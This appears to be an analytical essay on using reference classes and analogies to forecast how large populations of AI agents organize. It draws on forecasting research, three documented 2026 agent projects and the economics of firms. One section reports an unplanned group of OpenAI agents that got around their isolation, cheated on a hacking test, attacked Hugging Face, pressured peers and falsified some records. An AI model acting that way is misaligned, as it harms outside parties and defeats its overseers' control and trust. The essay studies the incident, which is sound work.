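# Choosing reference classes for forecasts of how populations of AI agents will organize

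## Reference classes, analogies and what has to match

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. Companies now run thousands of agents on single projects. Agents that affect one another's work form a population, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. A population's organization is how it divides and assigns work, shares information and settles conflicts. No one has decades of records on how such populations organize, so forecasters draw on systems they know better, such as human firms, insect colonies, microbial communities, markets and software ecosystems. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists, philosophers and forecasting researchers had studied how to use precedents well and how people misuse them. A common starting point is the story of a school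 textbook.

### The curriculum project

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. The team had met every Friday for about a year, drafted a syllabus and a couple of chapters, and tried out a few lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The estimates clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

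One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and knew the histories of several other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch. Kahneman asked him how long those teams had needed from the same stage onward. Fox answered that about 40 percent had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the others had taken seven to ten years. When Kahneman asked how their team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average. The team debated for a few minutes and carried on. It completed the book eight years later, but by then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used it.

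Fox's other teams make up a reference class, a set of past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate for a new one. A forecast that starts from those outcomes takes the outside view. The team took the inside view when it estimated two years from the details of its own case, such as the number of chapters still to write and the time the first two had taken. Fox knew both those details and the other teams' record, but his private estimate fell in the same narrow range as everyone else's because he had never connected that record to his own team's project until Kahneman asked.

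The plan left out troubles that nobody could have listed in advance, such as the divorces, illnesses and difficulties with bureaucracies that held up the work. Each was improbable, but some trouble of that sort was likely in so large a project. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers generally treat their problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman's remedy is to start with a baseline prediction, based only on the category a case belongs to, and then adjust it for what is known about the case. For the height of a woman in New York City, the baseline is the average height of women there. A forecaster who learns that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team would raise the estimate. For the textbook, the baseline was a 40 percent chance of failure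 and seven to ten years of work, and Fox's ranking of the team made the forecast slightly worse.

Kahneman admits that one accurate forecast proves little. He calls this one's accuracy a fluke, and Fox's figures came from memory. Kahneman's general argument for the outside view requires that the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. In a 2023 interview excerpted by the blog Conversable Economist, he called the choice "pretty obvious" for the textbook and said that other cases have no single answer. The class for a new film could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre.

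### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn observed in 1876 that any single thing has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and consumptives die at different rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the reference class problem, and recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability each face a version of the problem, though many philosophers have thought it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. A forecaster who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts about a case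 should set it.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, use an example in which a thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 pay. The attendees include 10 former boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and 3 Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent if he is classed as an attendee, 10 percent as a former scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. The class that fits him most closely, Canadian former scouts, has no other member. The three frequencies differ, but in this version of the example the overlap between the groups happens to settle the question. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so at least one of them must belong to both groups. Alfred is the only person who does, so he must have paid.

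Real cases rarely have one obvious reference class. A life insurer will find nobody exactly like a given customer, so it has to count people who differ from her in some ways. It can widen the class by loosening the match on age, weight, occupation or medical history, and each choice gives a different death rate.

Roth and Tolbert prove that the problem eases when there are many predictions. Their procedure applies when, for example, a hospital has two models that each give every patient a probability of readmission. Both models match the observed averages in every group anyone has checked, but their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a share ε of patients.

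1. Collect the patients on whom the models differ by more than ε, and split them into those whom the first model rates higher and those whom the second rates higher. One of these groups holds at least ε/2 of all patients.
2. Within that group the two models' average predictions lie more than ε apart. Whatever share of the group actually returns to the hospital, at least one model's average misses it by more than ε/2.
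3. Correct that model on that group. The correction lowers its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
4. Repeat. Each correction lowers the score by an amount of the order of ε³, and the score cannot fall below zero, so the process ends after at most roughly 1/ε³ rounds.

Roth and Tolbert estimate that correcting two models that start with Brier scores of 0.1 or less takes around 800 rounds and at most 34,000 data points. With 95 percent confidence, the corrected models then agree to within 0.05 on 95 percent of patients. Each is also at least as accurate as before, so nobody has a reason to prefer the old ones.

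The method works because the hospital can count how many of its thousands of patients return. It does not solve Venn's problem for a single prediction. Forecasts of how AI populations will organize are much closer to the single case. Only a handful of large populations have left a public record, and even those few are hard to treat as one class because the models and tools inside them change within months. If a forecaster who starts from firms disagrees with one who starts from ant colonies, they have no file of 34,000 outcomes against which to check either forecast.

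### From frequencies to mechanisms

Calling firms or ant colonies a reference class for AI agents raises a further problem, because a population of agents is neither a firm nor a colony. The 40 percent from Fox's teams applied to Kahneman's because they were all curriculum teams. A frequency from firms, even a million of them, carries over to agents only if whatever produced it in firms is also at work among agents. The comparison is therefore an analogy, which proposes that a mechanism found in one kind of system, the analogue, also operates in the new case.

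Any two things are alike in some respect, so anyone drawing an analogy needs a way to tell which similarities matter. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, a law-review article, gives the example of a green hat and a green truck, which are alike in being green. The most influential psychological account of how people understand analogies is structure mapping, proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983). It distinguishes attributes, which describe one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Higher-order relations connect other relations, often causally (the planet revolves around the sun *because* the sun attracts it). On this account, people interpret an analogy by matching the objects, dropping their attributes, and trying to keep the relations, favoring those that belong to a connected system.

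The analogy between a battery and a reservoir depends only on both storing potential energy and releasing it to power something else. Whether they match in shape, size or material doesn't matter. People also prefer to carry over relations that are connected to one another. In Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system, they carry over the sun's being more massive than a planet to the nucleus and the electron, but not its being hotter. Unlike heat, mass belongs to a system in which force, distance, mass and motion constrain one another, so a change in one forces a change in the rest. If the planet were the more massive body, for example, the sun would revolve around it.

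Gentner sorts comparisons by what the two sides share:

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Gentner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another star system and ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom and the solar system |
| Abstraction | Few | Many | The atom as a central force system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower and the sun |
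| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee and the solar system |

Fox's comparison was close to literal similarity. Gentner treats the difference between literal similarity and analogy as a matter of degree, and the difference between a reference class and an analogue is also one of degree. The fewer attributes the cases share, the more the forecast has to rest on the relations they share. An abstraction differs from an analogy in that it starts without any particulars to discard. For example, "Groups whose members cannot message one another coordinate through marks in their surroundings" would be an abstraction that could cover both ants and software agents.

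Even a good mapping between two cases yields only candidate inferences. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), a survey of the research, lists the checks: the correspondences must be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is already known about the new case, and where there is a goal, the inferences should bear on it. The survey also reports that people are biased toward recalling cases that resemble the new one on the surface. Trench and Minervino asked people to argue for a course of action by drawing on films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 percent retrieved and used the film when the situation resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when the situation shared only its structure. Experts are better at recalling cases by structure alone, at least within their own field.

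The industry calls a large population of AI agents working in parallel a "swarm", a word that brings bees and ants to mind whether or not the agents coordinate like insects. The analogy people choose affects what they look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as tuning forks, and so searched the light of the elements for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator.

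### Do disciplined analogies forecast better?

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure meant to limit such habits. Experts list analogies to the target situation, rate how similar each one is, and match each analogy's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the target. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the experts can't blend their analogies into an overall impression. In forecasts of decisions in eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and having experts work together did not improve accuracy. Among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience with the closest one, the figure was 60 percent.

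The gain looks real but rests on few forecasts. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green 2003), a doctoral thesis that also used eight conflicts, gives the counts for a nearly identical result. Working alone, 41 experts made 60 forecasts with structured analogies, of which 27 (45 percent) were correct, and 96 forecasts without them. A few lucky guesses among the 60 would shift the rate by several points. The 60 percent figure needs more caution, since it describes experts who happened to have good analogies at hand, and conflicts with close and familiar precedents may be easier to predict.

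An expert's confidence in a forecast is a poor substitute for the procedure. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarizes a study of unaided expert forecasts. The 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28 percent accurate, and the 35 low-confidence forecasts were 41 percent accurate.

Green's thesis also tested a method that forecast better than analogies. Groups of students acted out each conflict, and their decisions matched the real ones in 62 percent of 105 forecasts. Game theorists were right in about a third of their 98 forecasts. Forecasters of AI populations can do something similar and arguably better, because they can run a small population of actual agents. But a run with twenty agents doesn't show whether a pattern would hold among two thousand.

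All of these tests used analogies from human conflicts to forecast other human conflicts. Nobody has tested comparisons as distant as the one between a bacterial colony and a group of language models, so the 46 percent is not an estimate of how well such comparisons would do. The part of the method worth keeping is its sequence, in which forecasters list several analogues, rate their similarity feature by feature, and only then derive predictions from them.

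### The dispute over outside views of AI

Writers on the future of AI have argued for years over which precedents to forecast from. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), Manheim asks what reference class would predict the impact of AI over a decade. Manheim guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would choose supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, might choose the evolution of intelligence, sped up to match the pace of computers. The choice of class largely determines the forecast, because most technologies announced as revolutionary change less than their promoters hoped, while the evolution of human intelligence transformed the planet.

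Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of reference class. It collects reference classes for the risk that AI far more capable than humans causes human extinction by 2070. These include other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons; the arrival of a much more intelligent species; earlier inventions that seemed threatening; and defects in consumer products. Different ways of combining and interpreting them gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that such AI would come to control ranged from 5 to 60 percent.

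Critics call arguments of this kind "reference-class tennis", because each side offers its favorite class and the discussion ends up resting on intuition. According to Freitas-Groff, Yudkowsky complains that people invoke the outside view to end a conversation, since they can dismiss any objection by saying the method works even when it feels wrong. Freitas-Groff replies that a base rate should open the discussion, and that the spread of base rates across classes is informative because it shows which precedent a person must accept to reach a high or a low number. In this case, the more weight someone puts on what humans did to other species, the more worried that person should be. The reply is fair in that the spread makes disagreements visible, but Freitas-Groff still had to weight the classes by intuition, and a reader who would weight them differently can't use the frequencies to settle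 who is right.

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people had come to use "outside view" for trend extrapolation, loose analogies, deference to experts and suspicion of strange conclusions. It says they gave all of these the credibility that reference-class forecasting had earned on questions with real track records. The essay recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method actually used. Someone who claims that "the outside view" favors hierarchy among AI agents would instead say "firms have managers, and I think agents resemble firms", which is easier to question.

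Manheim recommends using several classes. One example in the essay is Tesla's stock price, which had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year. That range was no use as a guide on a day when the price was $1,800. Another is the survival of Kim Jong Un, who could count as a 37-year-old North Korean man, as a member of a family whose men had died at 46, 70 and 82, or as the dictator of a small nuclear power, a class with no other members. Each class comes from a prior model of what drives the outcome, so a demographer and a political scientist would start with different lists of classes. Kahneman gave similar advice in the 2023 interview, crediting the idea to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg. He suggested looking at more than one class and thinking further if their statistics disagree.

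Readers of Manheim's essay complained that it did not explain how to choose among reference classes, and the discussion beneath it produced a better answer than the essay had. Someone who models a stock price as a random walk no longer needs a class of similar prices. They need statistics on volatility, which they can estimate well from past data on that stock and similar ones. The forecaster starts with a causal model and uses it to decide which frequencies to collect. That order seems to me unavoidable for AI populations, since no frequencies exist for how they organize.

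### What to forecast and what to compare

Most questions about how a population organizes concern four outcomes. The first is who assigns work. Some members may direct others in a hierarchy, each member may choose its own tasks, or a person or fixed program may assign them. The second is how much members specialize, and whether they keep their roles or swap them from task to task. The third is how large a group can grow before adding members stops helping. The fourth is how groups fail, whether through one bad decision at the top, the same error in every member, a breakdown in communication, or members working against each other.

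An analogue helps forecast these outcomes only where it shares the structural features that produce them. A structural feature is a property of a system that causes its form of organization. Having thousands of members is only a surface likeness, since it is true of ant colonies, stock exchanges and agent populations and predicts very little about any of them. The following eight features are more predictive, and each can be checked separately in an analogue and in an AI population.

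1. One principal or many. A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts, and agents with a single principal can pool what they know, while agents with rival principals have reason to withhold information and bargain.
2. Individual or group scoring. If training or pay rewards each member for its own results, helping a colleague costs something, and the group needs rules or incentives to get help given.
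3. Copies or diverse members. Identical members can replace one another freely and gain little from permanent roles, but they form a monoculture, a population so alike that its members share the same faults.
4. The cost of communication. Where messages are slow or expensive, groups fall back on standing plans, fixed roles and local rules, and where messages are cheap the limit becomes how much each member can read and use.
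5. The memory of members and of shared records. Members that forget everything between tasks must keep the group's knowledge outside themselves, which favors stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment without direct instructions.
6. The cost of adding a member. A group tends to grow until one more member brings in less than it costs, counting the coordination cost, which is the time, messages and errors that arise because several members split the work.
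7. What selects or alters members. Natural selection, dismissal, bankruptcy and retraining each spread some habits and remove others, at speeds that range from geological time to an afternoon.
8. Whether identity and agreements can be enforced. Reputation and contracts work only if a member cannot shed its name or walk away from a promise, and without them a group has to rely on central control, on shared interests or on checking everything.

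The features interact, as mass and force do in Gentner's example. Cheap copying, for instance, makes new members less expensive and the population more uniform, so a forecast of larger groups should usually include more shared errors. Counting matching features is therefore a poor way to judge an analogue. An analogue that shares the feature behind the predicted outcome and little else is a better guide to that outcome than one that shares five other features but not that one.

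The features can also change more easily in AI populations than in any of the five analogues. Biology fixes most of them for an ant colony, and law and custom fix many of them for a firm. A developer can give a thousand agents a shared memory, then within days remove it and replace half the agents with a different model. A forecast about "AI agents" in general therefore has no definite analogue until the forecaster specifies which features the agents are assumed to have.

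## How three large groups of AI agents organized in 2026

Three populations of AI agents that worked between July and September 2026 are publicly documented in enough detail to check forecasts against. OpenAI and Anthropic each planned one for a mathematics project and published an account of it. The third formed without a plan during a test at OpenAI, and outside investigators later reconstructed what its agents had done.

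### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the speed of a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smooth could grow without bound in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity. In September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that a singularity can form in a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force acting on it. Most of what outsiders know about their work comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

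OpenAI's staff set the agents' goal. On September 1 they heard a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of seven mathematical questions, and they launched agents on all the problems still open and on a few others. The agents worked in groups of varying size and could message the other members of their own group. The official Navier–Stokes problem comes in four versions, two that would prove the fluid's motion stays smooth and two that would disprove it. Staff gave the proof and disproof versions to separate groups.

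In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a similar but easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). This result led staff to move agents off the other Millennium problems, give them the Euler solution and concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights, then drew on these in new prompts. The group that found the Navier–Stokes solution had received such prompts and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch. If the Euler team started no earlier than that launch, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted less than 40 hours.

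The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, or roughly 36,000 words if the text were ordinary English. The average doesn't show whether some agents sent many more messages than others, but it suggests that the agents did most of their work between messages.

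OpenAI does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the problem among themselves. A podcast interview with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*) offers a hint. According to Xu Chao (许超), in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese-language summary of the interview, Brown said agents can form their own division of labor, review and hierarchy. He also said that large groups lose time to communication, repeat work, and scatter knowledge among members who each see only part of the problem. These remarks do not include a figure for how much work the Navier–Stokes agents wasted. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported.

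The public dispute was over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the Euler equations with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck replied that the model had solved the Euler problem independently and by very different means, though its full Navier–Stokes solution used a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped improve its models. The dispute leaves some doubt about how much of the method the agents found by searching together.

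### A computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic's project used far fewer agents and left a much fuller record of how they worked. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents' job was to formalize it by writing out every step in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. Dozens of agents running on an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude did this in 11 days in August 2026, according to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

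Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they forgot which results depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The effort succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Chen, Marwaha, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, present it as a place where AI agents from many contributors can work on the same mathematics. It gave the team three things in advance:

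- A shared graph linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement, and any agent could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on.
- Each statement and its proof had their own files, so many agents could work at once without editing the same text.
- Every statement carried a description in ordinary language, which let agents search for results they could reuse.

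People designed this structure but assigned few of the tasks. They wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem, and Peng occasionally named a priority, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. The agents mostly found their next task in the graph. This is stigmergy, as described in the previous section, because one agent's finished proof changed what the others saw as ready. The agents also passed work to one another directly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, includes a step that one agent handed to another with an estimate of "weeks" and that the second agent finished in two hours and sixteen minutes.

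Other estimates in the timeline were just as far off. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. Kahneman's textbook team had made the opposite error and underestimated how long its work would take. Claude chose most of the excerpts itself, though, so they don't show how often the estimates were wrong.

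Agents usually checked that a statement was true before another agent tried to prove it. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing through a case without calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. Lean would have rejected any proof of it, but without the second review an agent might have wasted hours looking for one. Both reviewers were Claude agents, so copies of a model can catch some of each other's mistakes when they check in different ways. Mistakes that every copy makes are harder to find in a record like this because no agent objects to them.

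The main drawback was repetition. Around 40 percent of the theorem statements in the proof files are exact copies of statements in other files, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. According to Claude's own assessment, this happened because agents proved each statement in isolation, which also allowed so many of them to work in parallel. The files are also hard to maintain. After one upgrade of Lean and its mathematical library, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

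*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports a later experiment in which Anthropic removed most of the designed structure. The researchers gave the theorem to 1,000 agents without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They made one agent the lead and told it to split up the problem and assign the parts to the other 999. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work in a shared database, and kept their Lean files in a shared store. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the August team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

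The second team ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first had already proved, so its result is weak evidence that a large team with a leader and a plain database does better than a small one with a specialized platform. The second team also had a list of 60 statements, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, so people had already made the first and perhaps hardest division of the work. It is unclear how much of the remaining work the lead assigned, because the helpers could claim tasks from the database. The experiment does show that 1,000 agents can finish a job of this kind with general-purpose tools. While preparing it, Martin and colleagues found that hardware could limit group size. When the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent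 its own virtual machine removed that limit.

### A population that nobody planned

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. This group was cheating on the test, and about 700 of its members attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, while doing so. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

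Nobody set a goal for the group. Each agent had its own task, but faults in the test made many tasks impossible, and the agents assigned them had a common interest in finding a general way to get a passing score. One agent set up the main message board on the evening of July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Questions and requests for help were very common that first evening, while most later messages shared information or ideas. By the end of July 13, the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, about 60 per agent. Some agents with identical tasks formed their own teams.

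About ten hours after the board opened, an agent with the same task as the board's founder joined. The founder gave it a summary of the work so far, and the newcomer became the group's most prominent coordinator. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and reasoned that it should build a way to delegate rather than own everything. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, and many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that 9 had received work directly or indirectly from the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

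This hierarchy was loose. The coordinator sent only about 10 percent of all assignments during its active periods, and many agents were pursuing the same projects before it began to organize them. It also had no power to make other agents obey, and others took the lead when the work changed. After one agent posted a promising result and a second reproduced it, hundreds of agents dropped their work to follow it up, and another agent soon became an important coordinator of that effort.

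The agents also developed rules for using shared tools. They posted words such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to avoid interfering with one another's work. The rules helped but did not always work, and some disagreements turned into open conflicts.

More surprisingly, a number of agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to do this, sometimes with considerable pressure. The test graded each agent on its own task, so one would expect little of this from the scoring alone. But the recruiters looked for agents with little left to lose, and told at least one that helping would not lower its score. The agents' reasoning also showed a general inclination to help their "peers". It is not clear enough from the record how much each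 of these mattered to predict what agents would do if they had more to lose by helping.

The group's members also shared a mistaken belief that the grading included a certain check, and much of their joint work was aimed at getting past it. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never put that check in place. The agents had taken the idea from a paper about the test, and the founder passed it on to the coordinator as settled fact. Similar models might have misread the paper in the same way, or one misreading might have spread through the board. A forecaster would want to know which, because a more varied membership would help more against similar models making the same mistake than against one mistake spreading.

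Activity fell sharply on July 12, when many agents' runs ended, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grading. Losing the coordinators may have hurt the group, but it lost many ordinary members at the same time, so the episode is a poor test of how much the group depended on its coordinators.

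Wijk and colleagues describe several weaknesses in their evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their data missed a small fraction of the activity, including some messages on other boards. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read much of them. Some of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators state that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. The 10 percent figure is therefore an estimate, while the evidence that there was a coordinator and that work was delegated is stronger.

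The sample is also unusual. The investigators studied agents that had found the board, a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and many of them had tasks they could not complete honestly. Agents with solvable tasks may have had less reason to look for other agents.

### Training agents to work together

According to Xu's summary, Brown attributes the Navier–Stokes proof mainly to a very strong general model and puts the contribution of the multi-agent setup at no more than 10 percent. This is an insider's judgment and no experiment supports the number, but it is a useful warning against explaining a success by the number of agents involved.

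*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reports a second remark by Brown, about a difficulty OpenAI's researchers have met in training. When developers train agents in groups, the training easily collapses into a local minimum, a state that small changes only make worse. The agents then work independently instead of dividing the labor effectively. This may happen because a message is worth sending only if the recipient makes good use of it, and few recipients do early in training. An agent that stops to write or read messages therefore loses time and gains almost nothing. Training would then favor agents that ignore the others, and none of them would learn to cooperate.

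Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a related weakness. Agents stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. They work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request going in and a clear result coming out. Prove2Me suits this way of working because every request is a precise statement and every result is a proof that Lean can check.

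The unplanned group seems to contradict both observations, because its members divided up work as peers without a structure designed for them. One difference is that working alone was worth very little to an agent with an impossible task, whereas the trap Brown describes arises only when independent work is at least moderately worthwhile. If that explanation is right, spontaneous cooperation should be more common among agents that are stuck than among agents making steady progress on their own, and the July case would be a poor guide to ordinary deployments.

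### The populations against the eight features

Each of the three populations ran on one company's computers, consisted of copies of one or a few models, and could exchange messages easily. We can therefore learn almost nothing from them about agents that work for rival principals, and not much about groups with varied members. The groups differed in scoring and in the enforcement of agreements, but they also differed in their tasks and models, so we can't safely attribute any difference between the groups to a single feature. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the table describes the August team.

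| Feature | Navier–Stokes effort | Fermat formalization | Unplanned group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principals | One, OpenAI | One, Anthropic | One, OpenAI, but the group pursued aims that OpenAI had not set |
| Scoring | One shared goal; OpenAI has not described how it trained the agents to cooperate | One shared goal; Lean checked each proof separately | Individual, by each agent's own task |
| Copies or diverse members | Copies of one model, which staff updated during the work; groups tried different approaches | Copies of one model | Copies of more than one model, with many different tasks |
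| Cost of communication | Low within a group; staff used Codex to carry ideas between groups | Low, through the shared platform | Low once an agent had found the board |
| Memory | Prompts carried insights from group to group; little is public about members' own memory | Agents lost track of the project until a shared graph recorded its state | The board outlasted the agents that wrote on it |
| Cost of adding a member | Computing power, within a total of millions of dollars | Computing power, plus more repeated work | Almost nothing to the group, since newcomers found the board and OpenAI paid for the computing |
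| What selects or alters members | Staff moved agents between problems and replaced the model | Reviewers and Lean rejected faulty work, but nobody is known to have removed agents for it | Runs ended and new batches of agents arrived |
| Identity and agreements | OpenAI gives no details | The platform recorded each proof, and Lean made trust in its author unnecessary | Agents chose their own names, and their rules had no reliable enforcement |

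## Human firms

People often imagine thousands of AI agents working together as a company, and much of the vocabulary of agent software (managers, leads, reviewers, handoffs) comes from offices. Economists have spent almost ninety years studying why people work inside large organizations instead of trading with one another, and what stops those organizations from growing. They have proposed specific causes, so a forecaster can check whether each one is also present among agents.

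### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are good at allocating work. He answered that using a market has a cost, because a buyer has to discover prices and then negotiate and enforce a contract. When the work changes from day to day, it is often cheaper to hire someone and give instructions. On this account, a firm grows until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

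AI could lower the costs of both dealings between firms and coordination within them. In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) point out that cheaper dealings between firms favor small firms, while cheaper monitoring, reporting and routing of information favor large ones. Coase's theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether firms will grow or shrink. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses run with agents, expect small specialists to gain in fields where knowledge changes quickly.

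Coase's question concerns the boundary between one owner and another, but a forecaster of agent populations often has the narrower question of how large a group can get while its members work on one job. Theories of what goes wrong inside firms are more useful for that. In 1967 Oliver Williamson attributed the limit on size to loss of control. Instructions pass down through layers of managers, reports pass up, and each layer distorts them a little, so the distortions compound. If every manager has ten subordinates, directing 10,000 workers takes four handoffs from top to bottom. If each handoff preserves 90 percent of what the top intended, about 66 percent reaches the workers (0.9⁴). With a hundred subordinates per manager, there would be two handoffs and 81 percent would reach them. An agent that can follow a hundred others at once would therefore have an advantage over a human manager,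 provided its handoffs preserve at least as much.

Luis Garicano's 2000 account of hierarchies starts from scarce expertise. Most workplace problems are routine, and training everyone to solve the rare ones would be wasteful. Workers therefore learn to handle common cases and pass the rest up to experts, who spend no time on easy ones. This arrangement depends on members knowing different things. A thousand copies of one model have the same training, so a copy that passes a hard problem to another can gain only from what the other has read or tried since the work began. Garicano's reason for hierarchy applies better where an operator puts one expensive model in charge of many cheap ones.

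A cruder limit on direct contact is the number of pairs in a group. Six people form 15 pairs, twelve form 66, and the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort formed about 50 million. Those agents sent 2.7 million messages in all, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a single private message. Any group of that size has to rely on indirect contact, whether its members are people or AI agents.

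### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas and colleagues built limits of this sort into an economic model in which humans and AI agents sort themselves into competing firms. Every agent has two kinds of ability. Competence is skill at the tasks themselves, such as coding or writing. Coordination is whatever makes agents work better together, including clear communication and shared norms. In the paper's worked example, a firm with *m* members and average coordination *y* produces this much per member:

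*L* × exp(φ*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*), with φ = 7/4

*L* is the firm's competence. The exponential term is the gain from dividing the work, which rises quickly while the group is small and then levels off. The term (1 + *m*)^*y* is the gain from members building on one another's output, and 1/(1 + *m*) is the loss from splitting their attention among more colleagues.

A firm is at its best size when output per member peaks. To find the peak, take the logarithm of the expression, differentiate it with respect to *m* and set the result to zero. This gives φ/(1 + *m*)² = (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*), which rearranges to

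*m\** = φ/(1 − *y*) − 1

More competent coders make a firm more productive but don't change its best size, because *L* multiplies output by the same amount at every size. The table gives the best size for four levels of coordination. Its last column applies the same production formula to a group of 1,000.

| Average coordination *y* | Best size *m\** | Output per member in a group of 1,000, relative to the best size |
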